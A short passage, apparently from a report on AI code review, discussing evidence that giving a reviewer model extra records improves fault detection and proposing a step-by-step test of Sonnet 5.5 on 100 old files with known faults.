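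There is evidence that records improve reviews, but only for some kinds of records. Anthropic's bug tests measured the benefit of knowing the intended rule, though with unusually strong hints. Qiu and colleagues gave every reviewer the definitions behind each Lean statement but didn't test the same reviewers without them, so their results can't show how much the definitions helped. The company could make that comparison on 100 old files with known faults. Sonnet 5.5 would review them with the output alone, then again each time the company added another record, always in a new conversation. The company would count the faults caught and the false alarms at each step.
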